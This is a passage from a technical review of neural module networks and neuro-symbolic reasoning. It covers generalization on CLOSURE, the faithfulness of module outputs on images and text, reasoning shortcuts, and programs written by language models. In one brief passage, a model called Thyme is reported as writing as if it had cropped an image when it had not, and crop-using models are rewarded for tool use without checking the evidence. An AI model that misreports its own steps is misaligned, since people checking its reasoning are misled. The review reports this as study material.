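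|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spatial phrase | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 76.8% | 97.3% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Compared with a simple phrase | 65.3% | 96.1% | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| Compared with a spatial phrase | 66.2% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| After "or", with a simple phrase | 75.2% | 69.5% | 44.8% | 91.5% |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 70.4% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 88.6% |
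| After "and", with a spatial phrase | 63.7% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 86.3% |

Yi and colleagues' Neural-Symbolic VQA runs its programs exactly, so the low scores in the last three rows come from its parser. The parser had trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions with their correct programs but still could not reliably write a program for a new use of "and" or "or". The concept learner's failure on longer counting questions follows the same pattern.

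Even with the correct program, the feature-block modules got more than half of the "or" questions wrong. The operations in a program are supposed to fit together in any order, but these modules had apparently adapted to the specific modules they were connected to during training. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the large blocks of features passed between modules were the cause, since a block of 25,088 numbers can hold many details that only a module trained in that combination can use. Their vector modules keep only the highest value of each feature across the image, which leaves 128 numbers. The vector modules also receive the image directly and share most of their weights.

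To find out which change mattered, the researchers gave the image to every feature-block module, and separately built a version with shared weights that still returned full blocks. Neither came close to matching its CLEVR accuracy on the new questions, so reducing the output to a vector seems to be a key part of the improvement. With correct programs, the vector modules did about as well on CLOSURE as on the most similar CLEVR questions, except in the "and" test, where they scored 86.3% instead of 98.1%. But such a vector is harder to inspect than an attention map.

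Feature-block modules generalized almost perfectly in the SQOOP tree but less well on CLOSURE, and Bahdanau and colleagues left explaining the difference to future work. One possible reason is that the SQOOP tree never changes shape. Its relation module always receives the outputs of two character modules, whereas a CLOSURE question can send a matching module's output to "or", a combination absent from training.

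D'Amario and colleagues' results on CLOSURE, which tests new kinds of question, are consistent with this explanation. The grouped image encoders that had helped with new colours and shapes lowered Vector-NMN's accuracy on all seven tests. On "or" with a simple phrase, it fell from 91.5% to 70.3%. The researchers suggest that a network with more separate parts can form more different combinations, so an unfamiliar program produces a network less like any formed during training.

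Bahdanau and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by adding 36 examples from each test to the training data. With correct programs for these examples, Neural-Symbolic VQA reached 100% on all seven tests. Without them, it had to find the programs by trial and error. It still reached at least 99.5% on six tests, but only 51.2% on "and", because its search never sampled the right program. MAC improved to 93.0% on "and" but only to about 80% on the comparison questions. The systems that used programs tended to adapt either almost completely or hardly at all, while MAC improved more evenly but less completely.

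### The contributions of modules and layouts

The tree and the chain in SQOOP contain the same modules, so dividing a network into modules does not by itself make it handle new combinations. At k = 1, almost the whole difference between guessing and near-perfect accuracy came from the layout, which people had chosen because they knew how the questions were structured. Modules make that knowledge usable, because once the layout gives B its own module, the network can use what it has learned about B whatever B is paired with. How well this works depends on what the module learned from its training images and how much information it passes to neighbouring modules.

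Other researchers have tried to produce this match between modules and task through training. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) acknowledges that a modular architecture may not be enough and proposes a learning rule to align the modules with the parts of the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that, on tasks built by composing mathematical functions, separate modules learned the component functions up to a scaling factor. These tasks are much simpler than answering a question about a picture.

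The evidence on module networks comes from small models built before 2022 and from synthetic images, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The experiments with the best results also made the problem easier by using a correct layout for every test question. CLOSURE shows that accuracy can fall sharply when a learned parser has to supply the layout.

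## Whether modules do what their names say

CLOSURE showed that modules can fail even when the program is correct. The program specifies what each module should compute, but researchers have to examine the module's output to check that it did. Before 2020, they mostly did this by looking at a few sample attention maps, although Mascharka and colleagues had taken measurements on CLEVR. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured module outputs on photographs and ordinary text against correct outputs labelled by hand.

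### How a right answer can hide a wrong step

Their example is the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a picture of two dogs, only one of them black. The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the totals:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

If every module works as named, find[dogs] returns two dogs, the filter keeps one, and the answer is "false". A network trained only on final answers also gave "false", but its find[dogs] missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the find module was also doing the filtering.

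If find[dogs] returned only the black dog and the other modules worked correctly, both counts would be 1 and the program would wrongly conclude that all the dogs are black. The network correctly answered "false," so it must have made another error, and its filter output was also wrong.

The second half of the program shows how one module can learn to do another's step. If find[dogs] returns only black dogs and filter[black] passes them on unchanged, the count of black dogs is still right, so training does not correct either module. Andreas and colleagues had relied on other questions to correct such errors, but this works much less well if the module also receives information about the rest of the sentence, because it can then search for black dogs in one sentence and for all dogs in another.

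### Scoring the outputs on photographs

Subramanian and colleagues introduced the term "module-wise faithfulness" for this match between a module's output and its name. When they measured it on photographs, they supplied the correct programs so that a parser's mistakes could not lower the modules' scores.

The photographs came from NLVR2, a dataset in which each example pairs two pictures with a sentence that is true or false of them. The network builds on LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per picture, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that four types of module should return: find, filter, with-relation (which keeps objects that stand in some relation to others) and relocate (which moves from one thing to another, such as from a dog to its tongue).

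A proposed box matches a hand-drawn one if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision (here the share of selected boxes that match) and recall (the share of hand-drawn boxes found) combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, if a picture has two dogs and find[dogs] selects one of them along with three boxes that contain no dog, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. The scores below are averages over examples. A perfect set of modules would get only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits.

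| Counting module | Other remedies | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses image features | none | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | none | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Sum corrected for overlaps | none | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Sum corrected for overlaps | words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Sum corrected for overlaps | supervised outputs | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Sum corrected for overlaps | both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

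The first network is almost as accurate as LXMERT without modules (71.7%), but its modules rarely return the right objects. Their precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but their F1 was only 0.11, so they seldom had good precision and good recall in the same example. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples, precision was 0.069, which means that about 93% of the boxes the modules selected were wrong.

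The faithfulness scores depend on the scoring method. Pooling the examples gives 0.11 for the first network and 0.38 for the last, while averaging over each use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55. A more lenient version ignores selected boxes that partly overlap a correct one and gives 0.25 and 0.62, so some of the apparent failure comes from boxes that were nearly right. The last network is more faithful than the first by every measure.

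### Three remedies

The first network's counting module multiplies each box's image features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through further trained layers. These features describe what is in the boxes, so the counting module can do some of the finding itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities, but the counting module still returned the correct total of three.

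The plain sum removes this possibility, because it works like the concept learner's Count operation and has no weights to train. But it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes at 5% each add a nonexistent object to the count. The third version corrects for this by treating the boxes as points in a graph and learning to merge or discard them. It has fewer than 300 trained weights and no access to image features. Both sums raised faithfulness to 0.28. They could not raise it much further on their own, because many wrong sets of boxes give the right total.

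**Word vectors without context.** LXMERT gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. In "red car", the vector for "car" may carry the information that the car is red. A find module that attends only to "car" can then select just the red cars, which leaves nothing for the filter module to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues computed each module's input from only the words it attends to. For one sentence about llamas eating, the ordinary version of find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the vector for "llamas" included the information that they were eating and no llamas in the picture were. The version without context selected the llamas correctly. The change lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, possibly because the surrounding words also help to identify the right objects.

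**Supervision of intermediate outputs.** Training the find and filter modules on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?" before the main training raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy, even though GQA is a different dataset from the one used in the main training. GQA's photographs come with labelled objects, so the correct boxes were available. The modules were trained to give high probabilities to boxes that closely matched a labelled object and low probabilities to boxes that clearly did not.

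Together, the remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The new score is still only about half of what the detector's boxes allow. The modules also remained much worse with rare objects. On average, find scored 0.71 for dogs, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who checked only a few common objects could easily conclude that find works well in general.

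### Module networks for text

The text experiments build on a system from Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. It answers questions from DROP, a dataset about passages that describe football games and historical events. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", the program is

relocate(find-max-num(filter(find()))).

Here, `find` marks the field goals in the passage, `filter` keeps those from the second quarter, `find-max-num` selects the longest, and `relocate` moves from that field goal to its kicker. The modules pass one another attention over the words, much as the modules for images pass attention maps. Another module, `find-num`, links the marked words to numbers.

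Choosing the largest number is normally a discrete step, so Gupta and colleagues replaced it with a smooth one. The module calculates the probability that each number would be the largest of three random draws from its input. If the numbers in increasing order are N₁, N₂ and so on, and F(N) is the probability of drawing N or less, then

Pr(Nⱼ is the largest) = F(Nⱼ)³ − F(Nⱼ₋₁)³.

Suppose a passage mentions field goals of 20, 30 and 45 yards, and the find module correctly gives each a third of its attention. The maximum module then assigns 45 a probability of 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70, 30 about 0.26 and 20 about 0.04. If find instead puts all its attention on the 45-yard goal, the probability of 45 is 1. Training on the answer alone therefore favours a find module that picks out the longest goal, which is the maximum module's function, over one that finds every goal. Gupta and colleagues noticed the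 same tendency in questions about the shortest goal. Because the answer gives feedback only about that goal's length, the module for numbers learns to return only the shortest.

They addressed this with approximate labels for 5% of training questions. For a question about the longest touchdown, they treated the number nearest to each mention of "touchdown" as its length. A second measure, applied to all questions, pushed modules to link words with numbers, dates and names no more than ten words away.

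On a subset of DROP chosen to suit the modules, the system scored 77.4, compared with 76.5 for MTMSN, a network without modules. These are also F1 scores, but they measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. On counting questions, the system scored lower than MTMSN, 55.7 against 61.6. A count gives weak feedback about which events were counted.

### Faithfulness on text

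Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct words for every module on 215 DROP questions. If a module should return N phrases, its score is

I = −Σ log(total attention on phrase i),

summed over the N phrases. Lower is better. With three touchdowns and equal attention on each, the score is 3 × log 3 ≈ 3.3. If one touchdown gets 0.98 of the attention and the others 0.01 each, it is about 9.2. Even perfect attention can't reach zero when there are several phrases, so the scores are useful for comparing versions of a system but are not percentages.

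| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs supervised, module outputs not | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Programs and some module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No program supervision, with answer extraction | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program supervision, without answer extraction | 60.8 | 6.9 |

Supervising some module outputs cut the score from 11.2 to 6.5 but barely changed answer accuracy. The labels covered only find-num and find-date, but the find and filter modules that feed them also improved.

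The 8.4 in the third row is harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues call it a deterioration, but it is worse than 6.5 and better than 11.2. Their reasoning is still sound. Without a module for finding the maximum, the program for the longest touchdown is reduced to find[touchdown], and find has to select the longest one itself. In one passage, this version's find module missed a two-yard touchdown run.

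The last two rows concern a module called extract-answer, which predicts the answer from the question and passage without intermediate steps. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points because some DROP questions need operations that the other modules lack, but it made the other modules less faithful. When the parser chooses extract-answer, the other modules get no training from that question. Training with extract-answer also pushes the language model to do the reasoning inside its word vectors, which all the modules take as input.

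Leaving out such a module can also make the other modules less faithful. Gupta and colleagues found that when they trained on questions beyond the modules' abilities, the modules adapted to answer them and got worse at their intended operations. A designer therefore has to restrict the questions, add a suitable module for each new kind of reasoning, or accept less faithful modules.

### Does faithfulness help with new combinations?

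Subramanian and colleagues found that, on photographs, networks with more faithful modules were no better at generalizing to new kinds of programs, and the least faithful network tended to generalize best. One would expect the opposite, because a module that performs exactly the operation it is named for should work in any program. In three separate tests, they trained on short programs and tested on longer ones, trained on programs with at most one filter and tested on those with several, and trained on filters and relations separately and tested on both together.

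On text, the result was the opposite. A network trained on questions that involve a maximum or "greater than" was tested on questions that involve a minimum or "less than", with correct programs throughout. Supervising the module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

The text test depends directly on the intermediate outputs. If the find module has learned to return only the longest field goal, the minimum module can't find the shortest one, and supervision fixes this error. The tests on photographs used familiar operations in larger programs, where a flexible counting module could perhaps still compensate for bad inputs. The most faithful network for photographs also scored only 0.47 for faithfulness, so these tests can't show how well a truly faithful one would generalize. The results suggest that faithfulness helps when a new question needs information that an unfaithful module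 would have discarded.

A follow-up on DROP supports this. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, looked for pairs of questions that share a step. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both need find[field goal], which should return the same thing each time. If a and b are the two outputs, training adds the penalty

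KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a),

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is zero when the outputs agree, and it requires no labels for what they should be.

With these pairs, the faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5. These faithfulness scores are apparently not on the same scale as the 2020 ones. The network also did better on types of program it had not encountered in training.

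| New type of program | MTMSN | Modules | Modules trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex arithmetic | 44.1 | 29.5 | 47.2 |
| Maximum or minimum after a filter | 59.3 | 55.6 | 62.3 |

When given correct programs, the paired version reached 54.7 and 71.5, so the parser caused some of the remaining errors. The test sets were small, so the lead over MTMSN in the table could be noise.

Agreement between modules does not guarantee that they are right. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues linked questions through a constructed one, "What were the field goals?" Doing this only for questions about maximums and counts barely improved the faithfulness score, from 110.4 to 99.2 (lower is better). The network could avoid the penalty by returning only the longest field goal for the constructed question as well. Adding minimum questions made this much harder, because the same output would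 have to be both the longest and the shortest field goal, and the score fell to 25.9.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) claims a similar link for models that write out their reasoning about images. It checks each written step against the image and tests whether the model's behaviour changes when the image does. The second test is useful because a written step can be correct without influencing the answer.

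### Later measurements

Other research also shows that separate parts do not guarantee separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a simple network can have a fairly modular structure but almost no division of labour. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a more favourable result from Liu and colleagues, who trained Johnson and colleagues' type of module to mark regions of an image instead of answering in words. Because all the modules return blocks of the same size, Liu and colleagues could attach the last module to any earlier one and display what the earlier module had selected. Most modules did their intended jobs, although one only prepared the input for others. These modules may have been more faithful because a marked region provides much more information for training than "true" or "false".

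The closest recent parallel comes from vision-language models that can crop a picture before they answer. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large images. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any crop contained an object the question asked about, and at least one did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, made crops in fewer than 10% of its attempts and often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had none.

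A bad crop shows that the crop was not the evidence for the answer, although a person following the steps would assume it was. The answer was not necessarily a guess, because these models also receive the whole image. Hou and colleagues attribute the problem to training that rewards correct answers, or any use of a tool, without checking how the model used it. Their remedy, which resembles the supervision of module outputs, is a judge model that receives the question and the crop and gives a reward if the crop contains useful evidence. The resulting model used crops faithfully 1.3 to 2 times as often as other models that rely on them, with similar or better accuracy. The gain in faithfulness may be inflated, because the reward and the test apply nearly the same criterion to each crop.

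In visual programming, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision models. *Visual Programming* (2022) describes one such system, VisProg, which shows the input and output of every step so people can check them. But *ViUniT*, a paper on testing such programs, reports that 33% of correct answers came from incorrect programs. In those cases the program's instructions are wrong, which is a different fault from an unfaithful module. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine code and images, notes that even a valid program can pass irrelevant evidence through plausible steps.

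Ready-made models that stay frozen cannot adapt to one another's errors. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) examines ViperGPT, another system of this kind, on a task that involves detecting digits. When the detector missed digits, the errors carried through the program and led to wrong answers. Errors that carry through in this way lower accuracy, but they also make the faulty step easier to find.

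Training the vision models on final answers could again produce modules that don't do what their names say. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained them this way in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* by keeping the probabilities of intermediate results, as the concept learner does. VisProg's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. In one example, the model for answering sub-questions wrongly answered that a laptop was not plastic before this training, and answered correctly with 99% confidence afterwards.

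Some indirect evidence suggests that the vision models learned reusable steps. After training on GQA, the system improved by 4.1 points on a different dataset, while a network trained without programs improved by 1.7. But when Wan and colleagues deliberately corrupted half of the training programs by swapping modules or their inputs, accuracy on GQA still rose by 2.6 points. They present this as robustness, but it also means that accuracy can improve when many of the steps used in training are wrong. They also checked 100 examples per dataset by hand, but they were looking for the causes of wrong answers, so the check could not show how often a right answer depended on a wrong step.

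## When right answers rest on wrong concepts

Fixed operations, such as the concept learner's Count, cannot take over part of another step as trained modules can. But the learned concepts they work on can still be wrong when the answers are right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This differs from a spurious program because the program is correct and only the concepts have the wrong meanings.

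### Swapping zero and one

The simplest example uses exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a neural network reads two pictures of handwritten digits, a fixed rule computes the XOR of its readings, and training uses only the final answer. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the pictures | Correct answer | Digits as read | System's answer |
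|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gives the right answer every time even though it misidentifies every digit. More training data would not help, because the table already covers every possible pair. The programmer chose the names "0" and "1", and nothing in training compares them with the digits in the pictures.

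*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more serious consequences. A self-driving car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, the car still stops at the right times, but for the wrong reason. If the same network were reused in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

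### A formal definition

Let g be the true concepts in a picture, such as (1, 0) for a 1 followed by a 0. Let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports for such pictures, and β the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer. In the simple case where the network always gives the same reading for the same g, α is a reasoning shortcut if

1. α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of concepts,
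2. the network is able to learn α, and
3. β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

For the swap, α(1, 0) = (0, 1), and each pair has an XOR of 1. The full definition also lets α be a mixture, in which the network splits its probability among several readings.

The third condition covers only the training data, so a network that reads every training combination correctly but misreads a new one also meets the definition.

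### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the loss and the perception network.

Whether a system can get every answer right with the wrong concepts depends partly on the rule that turns concepts into answers. If two concepts, C₁ and C₂, can each be 0 or 1, the rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination, so a system can't get all the answers right with the wrong concepts. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the answer 1 for three of the four combinations, so a system can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

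Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both answers right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut. The system must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2.

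The usual loss measures only whether the answers are right. With the original two examples, a system could read both 2 and 5 as 4, as long as it read 3 as 1 and 4 as 5. A loss that also measured how well the system could redraw the digits from its readings would penalise this, because the system would have to draw both a 2 and a 5 from the reading 4.

A perception network that processes both pictures together can output the two digits in the wrong order, since the sum stays the same. Processing each picture separately prevents this.

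If one network reads every picture separately, you can also check a rule quickly by entering the same value in every position and seeing whether different values give different answers. Addition passes because 0 + 0 is 0 and 1 + 1 is 2. If the training data include a pair of equal digits for each digit, twice the network's reading must equal twice the digit, so no shortcut is possible. XOR fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0.

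### Counting the possible shortcuts

Because the definition refers only to concepts and answers, researchers can count a task's shortcuts before they train anything. If each combination of concepts always gets one reading, the number is

Σ [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over every α that the network can learn, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct reading from the count.

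XOR has four possible input pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map true pairs to reported ones. The answers stay right only if (0, 0) and (1, 1) each map to either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each map to either (0, 1) or (1, 0). This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

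In general, M combinations with the same answer multiply the number of valid maps by M to the power M. Suppose the driving rule lets the car go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ = 823,543 valid maps, of which only one is correct.

Listing the maps soon becomes impossible, since four yes-or-no concepts already allow 16¹⁶ of them, about 18 billion billion. The tool countrss instead writes the conditions as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has, under the assumption that the network processes separate objects separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, if two digits must add up to 3, a system can swap 1 and 2. According to Marconato and colleagues,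 the paper also provides a procedure that checks whether a task has any shortcuts, without estimating how many.

These methods count the shortcuts that a system could learn, which may far outnumber those it does learn. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on digit arithmetic and looked for right answers based on wrong digits. Xu found 94 cases in 40,000 checks, all in multiplication problems whose answer was 0. If one digit is 0, misreading the other does not change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all the cases shifted to 7. Twelve other answers also allowed shortcuts in principle, but no cases occurred with those answers.

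Many of the 94 cases were probably ordinary mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. Each training run averaged 9.4 cases, while independent misreadings at the networks' usual error rates would have produced 6.2. Shortcuts were much more common in a second experiment, which applied the rule of a CLEVR-like task to synthetic inputs instead of pictures. Twenty networks made 20,223 errors that left the answer right. The risk therefore seems to vary greatly between tasks, and a large count is a reason to check the concepts but is not evidence that they are wrong.

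### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts and penalise the network for predicting them wrongly. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts on digit addition and two benchmarks with simple shapes, but not on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam scenes. People have to supply the labels, which in the worst case must cover every combination of concepts. Yi and colleagues' scene parser shows why, since it failed on new pairings of colour and shape even though every training object had a shape label. Large pretrained models could produce labels more cheaply, but they sometimes get basic concepts wrong.

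A few labels can be enough when the concepts look clearly different. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor, which identifies the digits when the answers allow several possibilities. In the XOR task, one labelled 0 and one labelled 1 would rule out the swap. This method requires pictures of the same concept to have similar vectors. Marconato and colleagues report that anchoring concepts to examples also did not prevent all shortcuts on the dashcam scenes.

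When a system has to answer several kinds of question with the same concepts, fewer wrong concepts will still give right answers, but how many are ruled out depends on the tasks. In the two addition examples, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out the earlier shortcut. The system can still answer every question correctly if it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

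Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product as well as the sum. They state that only the correct reading then fits both examples, but this is wrong because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. A system that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger leaves only the correct reading. However, every extra task needs its own answers, and as this example shows, it is easy to overlook a remaining shortcut.

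Designers can sometimes catch wrong concepts without labels by adding a constraint to the rule. For example, if a red and a green light can never appear together, a system that reports a red light for every pedestrian will break the rule whenever a pedestrian is near a green light. This isn't always possible. Adding a constraint to addition, for instance, would change what addition means.

**Reconstruction** trains a second network to redraw the picture from the reported concepts. This penalises systems that merge two concepts, such as one that reads both 2 and 5 as 4. But it doesn't prevent swaps. If a system consistently reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, the second network can learn to draw a 0 for every reported 1. The second network also adds training, and redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

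**Reporting uncertainty.** When the other remedies require too many resources, a system can still indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. Ordinary systems tend to assign high confidence even to concepts they have learned wrongly. A method called bears trains several perception networks, usually five to ten, pushes them toward different solutions that all give the right answers, and averages their readings. In the driving example, the networks would give different readings for pedestrians and red lights but agree on green lights, so the average would be uncertain only about the first two.

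This uncertainty has to cover combinations of concepts. For a picture of 1 and 0 in the XOR task, a system that accounts for the possible swap should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each, since both readings lead to the right answer. If the system instead gives each digit a separate 0.5 chance of being 1, then (0, 0) and (1, 1) also get 0.25 each, and half the probability goes to the wrong answer. The bears method avoids this by averaging whole networks. NeSyDM, a newer method, trains a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later readings can depend on earlier ones.

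Neither method corrects the concepts, and both take more computation than an ordinary system, but they help people decide what to label. Marconato and colleagues report that asking for labels on the most uncertain concepts removes shortcuts with fewer labels than usual.

### Shortcuts in concept learners

Applying Marconato and colleagues' account to the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner is an inference from how its operations work, because they do not analyse that model. Whether the answers determine what "red" means depends on the kind of question.

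If every training question asked whether two objects have the same colour, the concept learner could learn to match colours perfectly without ever learning their names, because it answers such questions without using any colour concept. A system that first labelled each object with a colour could assign CLEVR's eight colour names in any of 8! = 40,320 ways and still give the same answers.

"What colour is the cube?" is different because its answer names a concept. A system that had swapped red and green would be wrong whenever the cube was red or green. The rule 2C₁ + C₂ is similar because each answer can come from only one pair of values for C₁ and C₂.

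The question "How many red things are there?" separates red from green only if some training scenes contain different numbers of each. "How many things are red or green?" and the metaconcept question "Do red and green describe the same property?" never separate them, because the answers stay the same when the two names are swapped. The driving rule never separates pedestrians from red lights for the same reason.

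CLEVR asks directly about colour, shape, size and material, so the concept learner should link these names to the right properties. Mao and colleagues measured about 99% accuracy on object properties, which is consistent with this. But they could measure it only because CLEVR records the true properties of every object. Without such records or new labels, a person could not tell from a score of 0.95 for "red" which property the system had linked to that word.

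### When the system also learns the rule

In a module network, training determines the operations as well as the concepts, so both can be wrong. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a system that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. The system could represent odd as 1 and even as 0 and learn to subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but −1 instead of 1 for the missing pair. In such systems, labelling the concepts can make them accurate without correcting the rule.

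Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested whether a system that recognises its concepts correctly can also reason with them in new ways. They used small picture puzzles similar to Sudoku. Their systems use logic tensor networks, which calculate how well a proposed solution satisfies a set of logical rules on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can improve the solution.

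They compared three models:

- The "grounding-only" model goes from the picture to a full solution in one pass.
- The full model starts from the same kind of picture but works in steps. It keeps a table of how probable each digit is in each cell. At each step it adjusts the table to fit the rules better, then partly commits to the most likely digits before continuing. Training compares the table with the correct solution after every step.
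- The "reasoning-only" model works in the same steps but receives the digits as symbols instead of pictures.

The first test used digits 5 to 9 after training on 0 to 4. The second added arithmetic constraints, as in KenKen puzzles, after training only on the Sudoku rule that digits must not repeat. The third used puzzles that needed longer chains of deduction than the training puzzles did.

| Test | Grounding-only | Full model |
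|---|---|---|
| New digits | 8% (4 of 50) | 62% (31 of 50) |
| New relations | 22% | 52% |
| Longer chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |
| Overall, as reported | 11.3% | 51.2% |

The average of the full model's three scores is 50.0%, slightly lower than the reported total, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison. The reasoning-only model solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full model. Shahid and Rothe conclude that symbol grounding is necessary for handling new combinations but not sufficient, and that systems need separate training in reasoning.

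### How far the conclusion reaches

The results on these puzzles are good evidence that grounding is not sufficient. Both models that worked from pictures recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on, but only the one that reasoned in steps solved many of the harder puzzles. The other model's name, "grounding-only", is misleading. Training scored it on complete solutions rather than on digit recognition, so it also had to learn to solve puzzles, but in one pass. The experiment therefore compares one-pass solving with step-by-step solving that also gets feedback at each step, and it can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the extra feedback.

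The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. In the test with new digits, both models that worked from pictures misclassified nearly all of them, yet the full model still did well. Shahid and Rothe explain that it gave different digits clearly different vectors, so it could apply the rule against repeats without knowing which digit was which. As with "same colour?" questions, the labels don't matter, since renaming all the digits in a Sudoku does not break its rules. The full model therefore succeeded without correct grounding, at least if grounding means connecting a picture of a 7 to the symbol 7.

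The reasoning-only model also doesn't show what happens without grounding, because it received correct symbols from the start. Its lower scores suggest that training on pictures improved the reasoning. Shahid and Rothe think that uncertain readings may have forced the full model to learn a more robust procedure. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that grounding is necessary.

The conclusion also applies differently to systems with hand-written operations. The concept learner, for example, does not have to learn how to count or intersect sets. For such a system, accurate concepts and a correct program may be enough, as long as the list of operations covers the question. But someone has to supply that list, much as Shahid and Rothe supplied the arithmetic rules for their second test. The parser may also produce an incorrect program, as the parser of Neural-Symbolic VQA often did on CLOSURE.

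## Programs written by language models

The parser was the weakest part of many earlier systems because it often failed on new kinds of sentences. From 2022, researchers increasingly replaced it with a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and code and can often write a suitable program when given a few examples.

The resulting systems differ mainly in how they run the program. VisProg and ViperGPT run it as ordinary code that calls ready-made vision models, and each step passes one definite result to the next. LEFT and NeSyCoCo evaluate it as a logical expression with graded scores, much as the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner does.

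### Code that calls ready-made models

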